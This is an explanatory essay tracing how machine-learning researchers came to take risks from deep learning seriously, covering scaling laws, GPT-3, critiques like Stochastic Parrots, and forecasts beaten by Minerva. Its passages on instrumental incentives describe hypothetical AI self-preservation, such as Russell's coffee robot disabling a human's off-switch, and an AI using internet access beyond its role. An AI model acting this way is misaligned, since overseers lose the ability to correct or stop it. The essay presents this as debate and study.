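# How machine-learning researchers came to take danger from deep learning seriously, 2021 to 2022

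## What was in dispute, and what researchers believed before 2020

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Deep learning has been its leading method since 2012. Through the rest of that decade, several of the field's best-known researchers dismissed the idea that deep learning might one day produce machines dangerous to humanity, or thought the danger too distant to be worth working on. In 2021 and 2022, more of their colleagues came to take the danger seriously. The change is easy to exaggerate, because some researchers had worried all along, others were never persuaded, and people who spoke of "AI risk" often meant different things.

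A deep-learning system is a neural network, a large set of simple numerical units arranged in layers. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) describes the usual arrangement in *Deep Learning*. Input units represent data such as pixels or words, output units represent the possible answers, and the layers between them are called "hidden". A network is deep if it has many hidden layers. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. These weights make up most of the network's parameters, and nobody chooses them by hand.

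Training chooses them. Suppose the task is to read handwritten digits. The network receives an image of a 2 and, since its weights start out random, gives a useless answer. A formula, the loss, measures how far that answer lies from the correct label. An algorithm called back-propagation works out how much the loss L would change if any one weight w changed slightly, and gradient descent then moves every weight a small step (of size η) in the direction that lowers the loss:

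w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

After many such steps over many labelled images, the network has learned a mapping from inputs to outputs, and a picture of a 2 tends to produce the answer "2". No programmer wrote a rule for recognising a 2, and anyone who looks for one inside the network finds only millions of numbers.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network with 60 million parameters on roughly a million images. The network achieved the best results to that date on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to score and compare models. The same kind of training works on text. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, and it can write by doing this repeatedly. Scaling means improving models by adding parameters, data and computation, with little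 change of method.

The digit-reader is intelligent in a narrow way but in no sense alive, because it maps an image to a label and stops. "Digital life" means software that acts on its own, keeps itself running and can copy itself. The term does not imply consciousness or much intelligence. A computer virus, for example, spreads and persists with almost no intelligence.

### Three separate claims

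Warnings about dangerous AI usually combine three claims. The capability claim is that deep learning can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The agency claim is that such a system would behave as an independent agent, pursuing goals over time and despite interference. The danger claim is that this agent would do serious harm, in the worst case to everyone.

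A person can accept any of these claims without accepting the next. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador were willing to imagine armies of superintelligent robots but insisted that the robots would remain under human command. The roboticist Hans Moravec went a step further and rejected the last claim. As Scott Alexander recounts in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), Moravec predicted that machines would surpass people by 2050 and end human dominance, and he welcomed them as humanity's evolutionary heirs. Danger does not require agency, either, since people can aim an obedient machine at other people; LeCun and Zador thought it almost certain that someone would weaponise AI. A researcher who "does not believe in AI risk" might therefore be denying any of several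 claims, and identifying which one changes how the doubts of the 2010s look.

### Doubts about what deep learning could become

Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he moved to the Chinese search company Baidu. In an early 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he saw no realistic path from the software he and his colleagues wrote to software that would "turn evil". He said he did not work on preventing that for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Hundreds of years from now, people might have colonised Mars and be dying of pollution there, which would make the problem pressing, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported the comparison from a conference in March 2016, and the Stanford Graduate School of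 Business (2017) reported it again a year later. Each time, Ng also said that he did worry about machines displacing workers.

Ng also had a technical reason. Systems that translated between English and Chinese had by then processed far more parallel text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that the human learning algorithm must be very different, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". A researcher could accept either this doubt about capability or the judgement about priorities in his Mars remark without accepting the other.

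In 2016, researchers disputed whether superintelligence could be a threat if it was decades away. Oren Etzioni, a well-known AI researcher, had asked colleagues when it would arrive, and 67.5 percent chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and took the result to show that few experts saw a threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the field's standard textbook, had given that answer himself and was still worried. They wrote that Etzioni's logic would also mean ignoring catastrophic risks from climate change. They were right that a late date does not refute the claim of danger, but their point does not show what useful work anyone could do decades in advance. Ng's stated reason for staying out was that he did not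 know what that work would be.

Marcus's critique is the most detailed statement of the capability doubt. He listed ten problems with deep learning. It needed too much data, transferred poorly to new situations, had no natural way to represent hierarchical structure such as clauses within sentences, and struggled with inferences that went beyond the given text. It was also opaque, made little use of prior knowledge, and did not separate causes from correlations. Finally, it depended on the world staying stable, was easy to fool, and was hard to build reliable products on.

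Marcus argued that most of these had one cause, which was that networks could interpolate among examples they had seen but could not extrapolate beyond them. He illustrated this with an experiment from 1997, in which he trained small networks to return whatever number they received, f(x) = x. The numbers were in binary, and all the training examples were even. The networks then returned new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one. Given 15 (1111 in binary), a network would answer 14 (1110). The final digit had been 0 in every training example, so the network had never been trained to output a 1 there. Adding units and layers did not help.

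He found the same weakness in the celebrated systems of the 2010s. A successor to DeepMind's Atari-playing program had mastered the brick-breaking game Breakout but failed when researchers at the company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to passages in a reading test, the mean accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75 to 36 percent. Some researchers within the field had also raised concerns. Marcus cited Hinton on "exponential inefficiencies" that might lead to the demise of the dominant type of image network, and François Chollet, a Google researcher, on diminishing returns in vision and speech.

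Marcus inferred that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and that general intelligence would need other tools beside it. He did not propose abandoning deep learning, which he called a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers. His evidence about the systems of 2017 is strong, but his inference about later ones depends on the failures persisting at much larger scale. He conceded that with infinite data and computation "there might be little need for any other technique". Nobody could settle by argument how far a very large but finite amount would go. He discussed danger only in a parenthesis. Apocalyptic fears seemed to him, for now, to be science fiction, and his own largest fear was that the field would fix on one limited class of models and neglect better ideas.

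### Doubts about whether machines would want anything

LeCun's objection was different because it would apply even to very capable machines. He and Zador argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two evolved together in primates, but LeCun and Zador held that intelligence is only the ability to pursue a goal and does not itself produce a wish for power. Animals acquired a survival instinct through natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so "intelligence and survival are decoupled" and machines will serve whatever goals people set. As a sign that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, they pointed to orangutans, which are highly intelligent. Competing males sometimes fight over females, but the females do not seek dominance. They took other risks seriously, including economic disruption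 and failures in life-critical systems.

The argument is a good answer to the fear of a machine that becomes conscious and turns on its makers. Many people had that fear, and researchers were tired of it. Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*, quotes Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, calling such predictions "simply not realistic".

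Russell agreed that machines waking up was not the main worry. "The primary concern is not spooky emergent consciousness", he wrote in a comment of November 2014 that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford reproduced. He was concerned about the ability to make high-quality decisions in the service of the wrong goal. A sufficiently capable system would try to stay in existence and gain resources because both help with whatever task it has, even if no one had built in an instinct to do so. In slides for a 2017 conference of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, Russell made the point with a joke, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Such reasons are called instrumental incentives.

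The two sides debated on Facebook in September 2019, under LeCun's link to the essay, and a transcript survives as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a toy problem in which a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. A human has some probability p of switching it off first, and the robot can press a button that disables the human. If nothing else can go wrong, the robot succeeds with probability 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and with probability 1 if it presses it. Pressing the button is therefore the better plan for any p above zero, even if the robot has no hatred or love of power.

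LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build such a machine would give it a moronic objective. He argued that the robot would have no reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that designers would include safeguards from the start and could add more when bad behaviour appeared. People could also physically attack the machine, or use a second machine built to disable it. Zador questioned whether disabling the human was the robot's best plan.

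Russell's mathematics is correct for the problem he posed. It shows that a built-in instinct is unnecessary, which weakens the essay's evolutionary argument, but it cannot show how often real systems would have such simple objectives. LeCun conceded in his reply that safeguards are needed, but his argument depended on confidence that engineers would see what to guard against, or survive the mistakes they learned from. By the end, the two disagreed less about what machines would want than about how much room for error there would be in developing AI.

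### What researchers thought worried people had got wrong

Ng, Marcus and LeCun were prominent, so their views are a poor guide to what the field as a whole thought. The *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, drew on a broader sample. It asked machine-learning researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of the research, and what the most important misunderstandings were. Of the 118 who answered, 74 described a misunderstanding. AI Impacts sorted their free-text answers into categories and published the results in 2017.

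| Misunderstanding | Answers (of 74) |
|---|---|
| Underestimate the distance to AGI at the present rate | 13 |
| Think AI will control us or be in conflict with us | 11 |
| Overestimate the state of the art in other ways | 10 |
| Underestimate the distance to generality and open-ended tasks | 9 |
| Expect humans to become obsolete | 7 |
| Let fiction influence them too much | 7 |
| Expect AI to be human-like or sentient | 6 |
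| Expect sudden or surprising events | 5 |
| Think AI will go outside its programming | 5 |
| Take their view from poor reporting | 5 |
| Wrongly equate intelligence with something else | 4 |
| Underestimate systemic social risks | 2 |
| Overestimate the distance to strong AI | 2 |
| Other ignorance of AI | 4 |
| Other | 12 |

The counts add up to more than 74, so some answers were counted in more than one category. Katja Grace (2017), who ran the survey with colleagues, read the three categories about distance and the state of the art as a single view. Her paraphrase of it, which also summarizes Marcus's argument, was that AI looked good in a few showpieces but often failed on slight variations of them, and that a system that could go out into the world and live successfully even as a rat seemed wildly ambitious. Doubts about agency, such as the remarks on conflict, sentience and programming,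 were less common but not rare.

Grace suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the disagreement. She thought researchers often assumed that nobody should worry about something decades away, and so concluded that anyone who did worry must expect it soon. The question's wording also encouraged respondents to find fault, and didn't specify whether it meant concerns like Russell's or those in tabloids. Respondents could also complain about misunderstandings without dismissing the danger, since two thirds of the researchers asked about Russell's argument called the problem at least moderately important.

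Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, collected the objections more systematically in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He sorts them into six classes, five covering priorities, technical matters, safety research, ethics and bias, and a sixth for the rest. They include Ng's distance argument, LeCun's point about drives, and several objections that neither man relied on. Yampolskiy is not neutral. He likens the sceptics to climate-change deniers, though he allows that doubt about future superintelligence is more reasonable, because no such system exists to test.

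One objection is that AI can stay a tool, like a navigation device, and never needs to become an agent. Yampolskiy answers that the boundary is fuzzy and shifts as a tool gains abilities. Another is that people can always switch a misbehaving system off. He replies that nobody can simply switch off a computer virus, though this comparison fits software that has already spread to other people's machines better than a program that runs in one building. Some people think a machine without a body is harmless, but he argues that internet access is enough to hire people, move digital money or order DNA. Some sceptics say that a system as clever as the worriers imagine would surely understand what people meant. He answers that it might understand and still optimise for something else. Others object that no one can do useful safety research before there is a superintelligence to experiment on. Yampolskiy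 cites the many papers that he and others have published, but their existence leaves open whether the work will apply to the machines that eventually arrive.

### The worried minority

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, did more than any other book to put the opposing case before the public. In his best-known example, as described in GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, the managers of a factory give an AI the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. The example illustrates how a modest-sounding goal can give a sufficiently capable agent reason to take resources that people need, and nobody offered it as a forecast. Bostrom wrote that his argument did not depend on AI being on the verge of a breakthrough, and he thought the experts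 he surveyed gave too little weight to the possibility that advanced AI would arrive late.

Russell put the case in terms that engineers could recognise. He wrote in the online magazine Edge that his field had worked hard on machines that maximise a given objective, but had left the choice of objective to others. As he put it, "Being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions." If an objective mentions only some of the things people care about, a strong optimiser will often push the rest to extremes. For example, a controller that scores a factory on output alone may drain the river if that adds a little output. Russell wanted the field to aim for intelligence aligned with human values rather than pure intelligence, and "alignment" has since become the usual word for getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. He thought the problem was hard but saw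 reasons for optimism, including the vast record of human behaviour from which machines could learn what people want.

He liked to cite Ernest Rutherford to colleagues who said there would be no danger for centuries. In September 1933 Rutherford called the extraction of energy from atoms "moonshine", and less than a day later Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but it doesn't help anyone tell which confident denials will prove wrong.

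Other researchers shared Russell's concern. In January 2015 he drafted an open letter that asked for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". According to Slashdot's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, thousands signed it, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Signing did not commit anyone to the view that AI was dangerous, so Alexander's list of May 2015 is stronger evidence. He compiled it in answer to articles that quoted only sceptics. Besides Russell and Moravec, it names eight living researchers and two dead ones, Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and thought the risks would start to matter in practice after that. Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on learning by reward, said that future AIs "will not be under our control". David McAllester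 thought the early stages of AGI would be safe and would give researchers something to practise on.

Alexander included people who had made strong statements about either a near-term leap in machine intelligence or extreme risk, so his list mixes belief in capability with belief in danger. No one in the passages he quotes names deep learning as the route. These researchers argued from the growth of computing power, or from what any very intelligent machine would do. Someone who agreed with Marcus that deep learning was nearing a wall could read all the passages and see no reason to fear the networks then in use.

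It is uncertain how small a minority they were. Dafoe and Russell report that when Bostrom surveyed the hundred most-cited AI researchers, more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad on balance. Alexander thought the camps disagreed less than they seemed to, since both wanted a few bright people to start working on the problem and neither wanted to ban research. LeCun himself had said that people should think about an AI uprising and take precautions even if it was very unlikely and distant.

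Few researchers had given the danger that much thought. There had been at least one formal review, in 2009, when a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence considered the idea that people might lose control of intelligent machines. Its members were sceptical overall, and they recommended telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. McAllester, who had taken part, wrote that most academics in computer science dismissed any talk of real success in AI. Alexander saw little evidence that most researchers with opinions on the risk knew the technical work on it. He cited an expert who had reassured readers that smart computers "won't create their own goals", when Bostrom's book was about how such goals arise. Yampolskiy made the same complaint six years later, arguing that being good at building AI does not make someone good at judging its safety, and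 that many who commented seemed unaware of the literature. Both men thought the danger was real and had an interest in finding their opponents ill-read, and at least one opponent, LeCun, knew the argument he was rejecting. But Russell, who talked to more of his senior colleagues about the issue than most, found that people who had never voiced concern in public were telling him in private that the field needed to take it very seriously.

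## 2020 and 2021: what larger language models did and did not show

By 2020 the research company OpenAI was spending enough on computation to test whether deep learning was nearing the limit that Marcus had expected. Text suited this test because the web holds a great deal of it and nobody has to label it, since the next word in a sentence serves as the correct answer.

### How loss falls as models grow

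In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and compared how well they predicted text outside their training data. The models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point assign a probability to every token that could come next. If a model gave probability p to the token that did come next, its loss at that point is −ln p. The loss is 0 when p is 1 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. The researchers averaged the loss over a large body of test text.

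For models with N parameters and plenty of training data, the average loss L followed a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, where N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

Making N ten times as large multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a cut of 16 percent. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 at 1.5 billion parameters and 1.93 at 15 billion, which means the probability a model typically assigns to the correct token rises from about 10 percent to about 14.5 percent. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by only 5 percent, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

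The regularity of the gains mattered more than their size. One curve fitted models whose sizes spanned six orders of magnitude, and changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of data and the amount of computation. A laboratory could therefore estimate how well a model would predict text before paying to train it. The results also suggested that most extra computation should go to bigger models and little to more text, a conclusion that DeepMind researchers corrected in 2022.

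The law is a curve fitted to measurements, and no theory explained it. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still calls the reason for the power law unclear, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the slope varies between experimental settings. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the curve at the largest sizes they tried, but noted that it would have to flatten before the loss reached zero.

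A model with lower loss predicts text better, including kinds of text it did not train on. Models that improved on web pages improved about equally on books and Wikipedia. It is much harder to tell which abilities come with the improvement, because the loss is an average over all the text a model predicts. The independent writer Gwern Branwen gives an example in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he wrote mostly in 2020. One model guesses at random whether a woman called Janelle is "he" or "she", and another always gets it right. Any reader would notice the difference, yet Branwen estimates that it changes the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character (a bit is the unit of loss when the logarithm has base 2). A model can therefore gain an important ability with hardly any change in its loss. Its loss can also fall because it has stored more facts, with no gain in reasoning.

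### GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had much the same design but only 1.5 billion parameters. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens.

Until then, people who wanted a language model to do a particular job usually fine-tuned it, which means changing its weights by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, instead put examples in the prompt, the text that the model has to continue, without changing the weights. To get a translation, they wrote some English phrases, each followed by its French equivalent, and ended with an untranslated English phrase. The most likely continuation is the French for that phrase. The model could take in 2,048 tokens at once, which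 was usually enough for 10 to 100 examples. This method is called few-shot learning, and in the zero-shot version the prompt contains only an instruction.

GPT-3 answered 64.3 percent of the questions in a trivia test, TriviaQA, from an instruction alone and 71.2 percent when the prompt also included examples. The higher score equalled or beat that of every fine-tuned system that also had to answer without looking anything up. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, GPT-3 scored 85. GPT-2 had scored 55, at a time when the best fine-tuned systems scored above 90. GPT-3 could also unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic and use an invented word in a sentence after seeing it defined once. It wrote short news articles that people had difficulty distinguishing from those written by humans. Brown and colleagues trained smaller models for comparison, starting at 125 million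 parameters, and found that performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. The benefit of examples in the prompt often grew with size as well.

GPT-3 did poorly on other tests, including ANLI, which involves judging whether one statement follows from another, and the reading tests RACE and QuAC. Some test questions had also appeared in the web pages it trained on. Brown and colleagues thought this made little difference to most scores, but they marked or withheld the results it might have affected.

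GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few dozen examples in its prompt, which seemed to answer Marcus's complaint that neural networks needed too much data. But Brown and colleagues left open whether it was learning the task from those examples or recognising one it had seen in training. If it was recognising tasks, it had still needed the data during training, and Ng's point about how little text people need still applied.

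All of this concerned the capability claim. GPT-3 continued a text and then stopped, just as the digit-reader gave a label and then stopped. Brown and colleagues did not test whether GPT-3 pursued goals of its own.

### The scaling hypothesis

Branwen had expected the curve to start bending before models reached 100 billion parameters. When it didn't, he concluded that the few researchers who had bet on size were right. Under what he calls the strong scaling hypothesis, researchers who have a suitable kind of network need only train ever larger versions of it on enough varied data, and more and more sophisticated behaviour will follow, up to AGI. He attributes a weaker version to DeepMind, where he thought researchers expected to invent the parts of a mind one by one and then enlarge each of them. His argument for the strong version, as it applies to text, has four premises:

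1. Loss will keep falling as models, data and computation grow, at a price that large organisations can pay.
2. What people write depends on logic, on cause and effect and on what they know of other minds, so a model that lacks these will make errors in prediction that a model with them avoids.
3. Simple patterns bring the biggest reductions in loss and run out first, so later reductions have to come from the deeper knowledge.
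4. With enough varied data, training favours general methods over memorised answers.

For the third premise, Branwen traces what happens as a model trains. An untrained model needs 8 bits to predict a character. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. Somewhat below that, the text can sound human for a few sentences, though it may describe someone as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead. People need about 0.7 bits. He argues that the remaining gap between the model and people consists of everything the model has not yet learned, such as the fact that ice cream in a freezer does not melt.

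His example for the fourth is addition. Tens of thousands of memorised sums might fit into the space that a general method of adding would take, so memorising works better at first. But the web contains far too many sums to memorise, and eventually the general method takes less space. The networks that Marcus trained on even numbers had no such pressure to generalise, because their shortcut worked on every training example. Varied data corrects failures of that kind, but not in situations nobody has written about.

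Branwen raised most of the obvious objections himself. He found the argument logically impeccable, but it still felt to him like a magic trick. Even if perfect prediction required understanding, training might never get close to perfect prediction. There might not be enough text, or models might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded him that none of these problems had appeared yet. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had quantitatively predicted that these abilities would appear where they did, and that nobody could say what a larger model would learn.

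He seems to be wrong in saying that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73. The first number is in bits, and the second appears to be in the natural-logarithm units that Kaplan and colleagues used. In those units GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by closer to a quarter. The correction slightly helps his case, because he projected that a thousandfold increase in computation would reduce the loss by about another 30 percent, which is at least as large as the fall that had so impressed him.

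It would count against the hypothesis if the loss stopped falling however much anyone spent, or if it kept falling while models got no better at problems that need reasoning. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, predicted the second. It accepted that people would make wonderful things with bigger models, but held that the models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and would only produce text that sounded more like the product of abstract reasoning. That forecast is testable only if someone says in advance how to tell reasoning from text that sounds like it. The natural test is whether a model can solve many problems with checkable answers that could not have been in its training text.

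Branwen wrote that, year after year, eminent experts had pointed to flaws in existing systems and assumed the flaws would last. He thought their comments on AI risk were worthless, because they would say the same things whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. This criticism is unfair to Marcus, who had named particular failures that anyone could look for in a later system. But Branwen reasonably asked those who gave AGI almost no chance within a few decades whether they had predicted GPT-3 in writing, and what specific result would change their minds.

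Branwen extended the argument to agency in a later appendix. He argued that a model that imitates human writing well enough can act like an agent when prompted to, because that writing is full of people making and carrying out plans. If he is right, a model could learn from text at least to imitate the drives that LeCun and Zador thought machines would lack.

### The octopus

Meanwhile, linguists were arguing that a language model, however large, would never understand language. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the dispute began with a blog post and a long Twitter argument in 2018. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) made the sceptics' case most fully and won a prize at the main computational linguistics conference that July.

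Bender and Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the intent a person uses it to convey, where the intent concerns something outside language. Understanding means recovering the intent from the expression. They argue that a language model cannot learn the relation between expressions and intents because it trains on expressions alone.

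Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A describes a catapult she has invented for throwing coconuts and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B used to respond warmly to similar messages, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" A is satisfied, because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, and the octopus can't give her any useful advice.

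Bender and Koller draw two conclusions from this, which need different tests. One is that the octopus has not learned meaning. Given their definition, it is hard to see how anything a model did could count against that, because even flawless replies would have come from form alone. For example, they acknowledge that software trained without any paired translations would seem to contradict them if it translated as accurately as ordinary systems, but they then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding.

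Bender and Koller's other conclusion is a prediction about behaviour, that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They argue that people keep finding new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that the octopus can only memorise, which contradicts Branwen's fourth premise. The prediction can be tested, and Bender and Koller gathered some evidence by giving GPT-2 the bear problem. One of its suggestions was to punch the bear and run to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six and ten. They wrote that this sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM" (language model). By the time of the conference, OpenAI had already reported that GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, could do three-digit arithmetic.

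One failed example does not refute the whole prediction. A model might copy sound advice about bears from a survival manual, so the catapult is the better test. A model would have to find the flaws in a device that nobody had described before, and do so reliably enough to help someone who built it. Bender and Koller also limited their argument to models trained only to predict text. They accepted that a system could learn some meaning from pictures, or from labelled examples that state how two sentences are related. As laboratories added other kinds of training, the argument would cover fewer of the systems in use.

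### Stochastic parrots

Emily Bender's next paper on the subject, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), written with Timnit Gebru and two others, asked whether language models could be too big and pointed to harms that people were already suffering. "Stochastic" means random, and a stochastic parrot is a system that combines words according to how often they occur together, without understanding what they mean.

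"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) began its list of risks with energy use. It cited an estimate that training one language system, including an automated search for the best design, released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The paper asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, whose islands may be under water by 2100, to bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi, the Maldivian language.

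Bender and colleagues also argued that a huge collection of text is not necessarily representative. GPT-2's training text came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that two thirds of Reddit's American users were men and nearly as many were under 30. Attempts to clean the data could make it less representative. The makers of one large collection removed every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual, and so lost writing by gay and transgender people along with the pornography. Models trained on such text reproduce its prejudices, and nobody can trace the source of those prejudices if the data is undocumented. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to collect only as much data as they could afford to document.

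Readers add to the danger because they are used to text having a person behind it, so they see intention in fluent text even when no one intended anything. They may trust a machine's answer too much, and others can deliberately exploit that trust.

None of these harms requires an AI that acts independently. Companies choose the data and use the systems, and other people suffer the results. The argument therefore does not settle the dispute between Russell and LeCun, and a reader could consistently share both Russell's worries and those of Bender and colleagues. Better models would not remove the harms, since more convincing text is easier to misuse. A very large model that treated different groups fairly, for example, would be evidence against this part of the paper, as would an affordable way to document a data collection of that size.

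Bender and colleagues also claim in the paper that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when these models do well on tests of it. They support this partly with the earlier argument about form and partly with experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from test questions and scores collapsed. If a model kept its score after the same treatment, that would undermine the experimental evidence but not the case about harm, because a system that understood people could still be prejudiced against them.

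### The risk in understating ability

In October 2021, Bowman (2021) argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that his fellow researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, had begun to make false statements about what models could not do in their effort to resist hype. He agreed that hype was a real problem.

One of Bowman's examples was Jia and Liang's test with distracting sentences, which Marcus had also used. The score of the best system they tested in 2017 fell from 81 to 39. By 2019 the score of a newer system, XLNet, fell only from 89 to 69 on the same test, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current deep learning. Bowman also picked ten papers at random from the model-analysis section of a 2021 conference. Five examined only BERT, a Google model from 2018, and none examined a model released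 after the summer of 2019. The delay could matter a great deal, since on one small test of common sense BERT did slightly worse than chance and the later DeBERTa scored 96 percent.

Bowman also objected to a popular kind of test built only from questions that some existing model gets wrong. A low score on such a test is little evidence about ability, since anyone can build one on which a given model scores zero. ANLI, on which GPT-3 had done badly, was one such test. He thought *Stochastic Parrots* had relied on results from a related method when it denied that models understood anything. He accepted Bender and Koller's argument under some definitions of meaning, but said it implied no prediction about tasks carried out wholly in language, so people who cited it as proof of poor performance had misread it. This reading is generous, given what Bender and Koller had written about three plus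 five.

Bowman's first reason for calling this dangerous concerned the same present harms that worried Bender and Gebru. Suppose a company uses a model to screen job applications and finds that it works well for the company's purposes. A researcher who says the model understands nothing will lose credibility, and the company will then ignore the researcher's accurate warning that the model discriminates.

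His second reason was that future systems might be far more dangerous. He told other NLP researchers that the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had drawn the attention of people who studied catastrophic AI risk to language models, and that the two groups barely talked to each other. He summarised the arguments for catastrophe, including those about instrumental incentives. He thought none of them was conclusive, but knew of none that anyone had easily refuted. He argued that NLP should put safety ahead of scaling if the people worried about catastrophe were right. If they were wrong, NLP researchers should correct them, because they knew these models best and one foundation alone had already put more than $200 million into the subject. Either response required an honest account of what the models could do. He gave Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars as an example of the complacency he feared.

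The paper is better evidence of careless citation than of what most researchers believed. In a 2022 poll, researchers said directly whether they thought language models could understand language. The old weaknesses had not gone away, since XLNet still lost 20 points when a sentence that would not fool a person was added to the passage. If the newest models failed the old tests in the old way, Bowman's complaint would be much weaker, because the outdated citations would happen to be accurate. He knew of no one who had run the Jia and Liang test on the best systems of 2021. He asked that anyone reporting a failure state which model had failed, whether much better ones existed, and whether the test was designed to trick it. He also hoped for better forecasts, but the scaling laws mostly predicted loss, and researchers had no comparable way to predict which abilities would come next.

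## August 2021 to August 2022: new results overtake the forecasts

Jacob Steinhardt, who studies machine learning at Berkeley, wanted to know how well people could predict the abilities of machine-learning systems. In August 2021 his research group paid forecasters to estimate the best score that any system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Such forecasts are easier to check than a claim that deep learning is nearing a wall. By the end of 2022, Steinhardt (2022) was telling mathematicians and AI researchers in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* that progress on one of the four benchmarks had been much faster than predicted.

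### The contest

That benchmark was MATH, a set of 12,000 competition problems for school students, with no multiple-choice options. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in specialised subjects, from high school to postgraduate level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what people are doing in short videos. The remaining benchmark measured robustness, using small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection whose pixels an adversary had slightly altered to fool the network.

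The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. They gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check both how far a result was from their central guess and whether it fell inside the range they thought likely. If their 90 percent intervals were well calibrated, about one result in ten should fall outside them.

In August 2021 the best system solved 6.9 percent of the MATH problems. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent in 2022, 21 in 2023, 31 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 forecast surprisingly high. His group had created MATH, and at least one person had told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. He thought most people would score below 50 percent, and said he would be "pretty impressed" by a system that got more than half right.

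### Minerva

Google announced such a system, Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts fell due. It solved 50.3 percent of the problems. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how they built it mostly from existing parts.

The researchers started with PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters that Google had announced in April. They trained it further on a 38.5-billion-token collection of mathematical web pages and scientific papers. The software that prepares web pages for training often destroys formulas, so they wrote a cleaning process that kept them. The training task was still to predict the next token.

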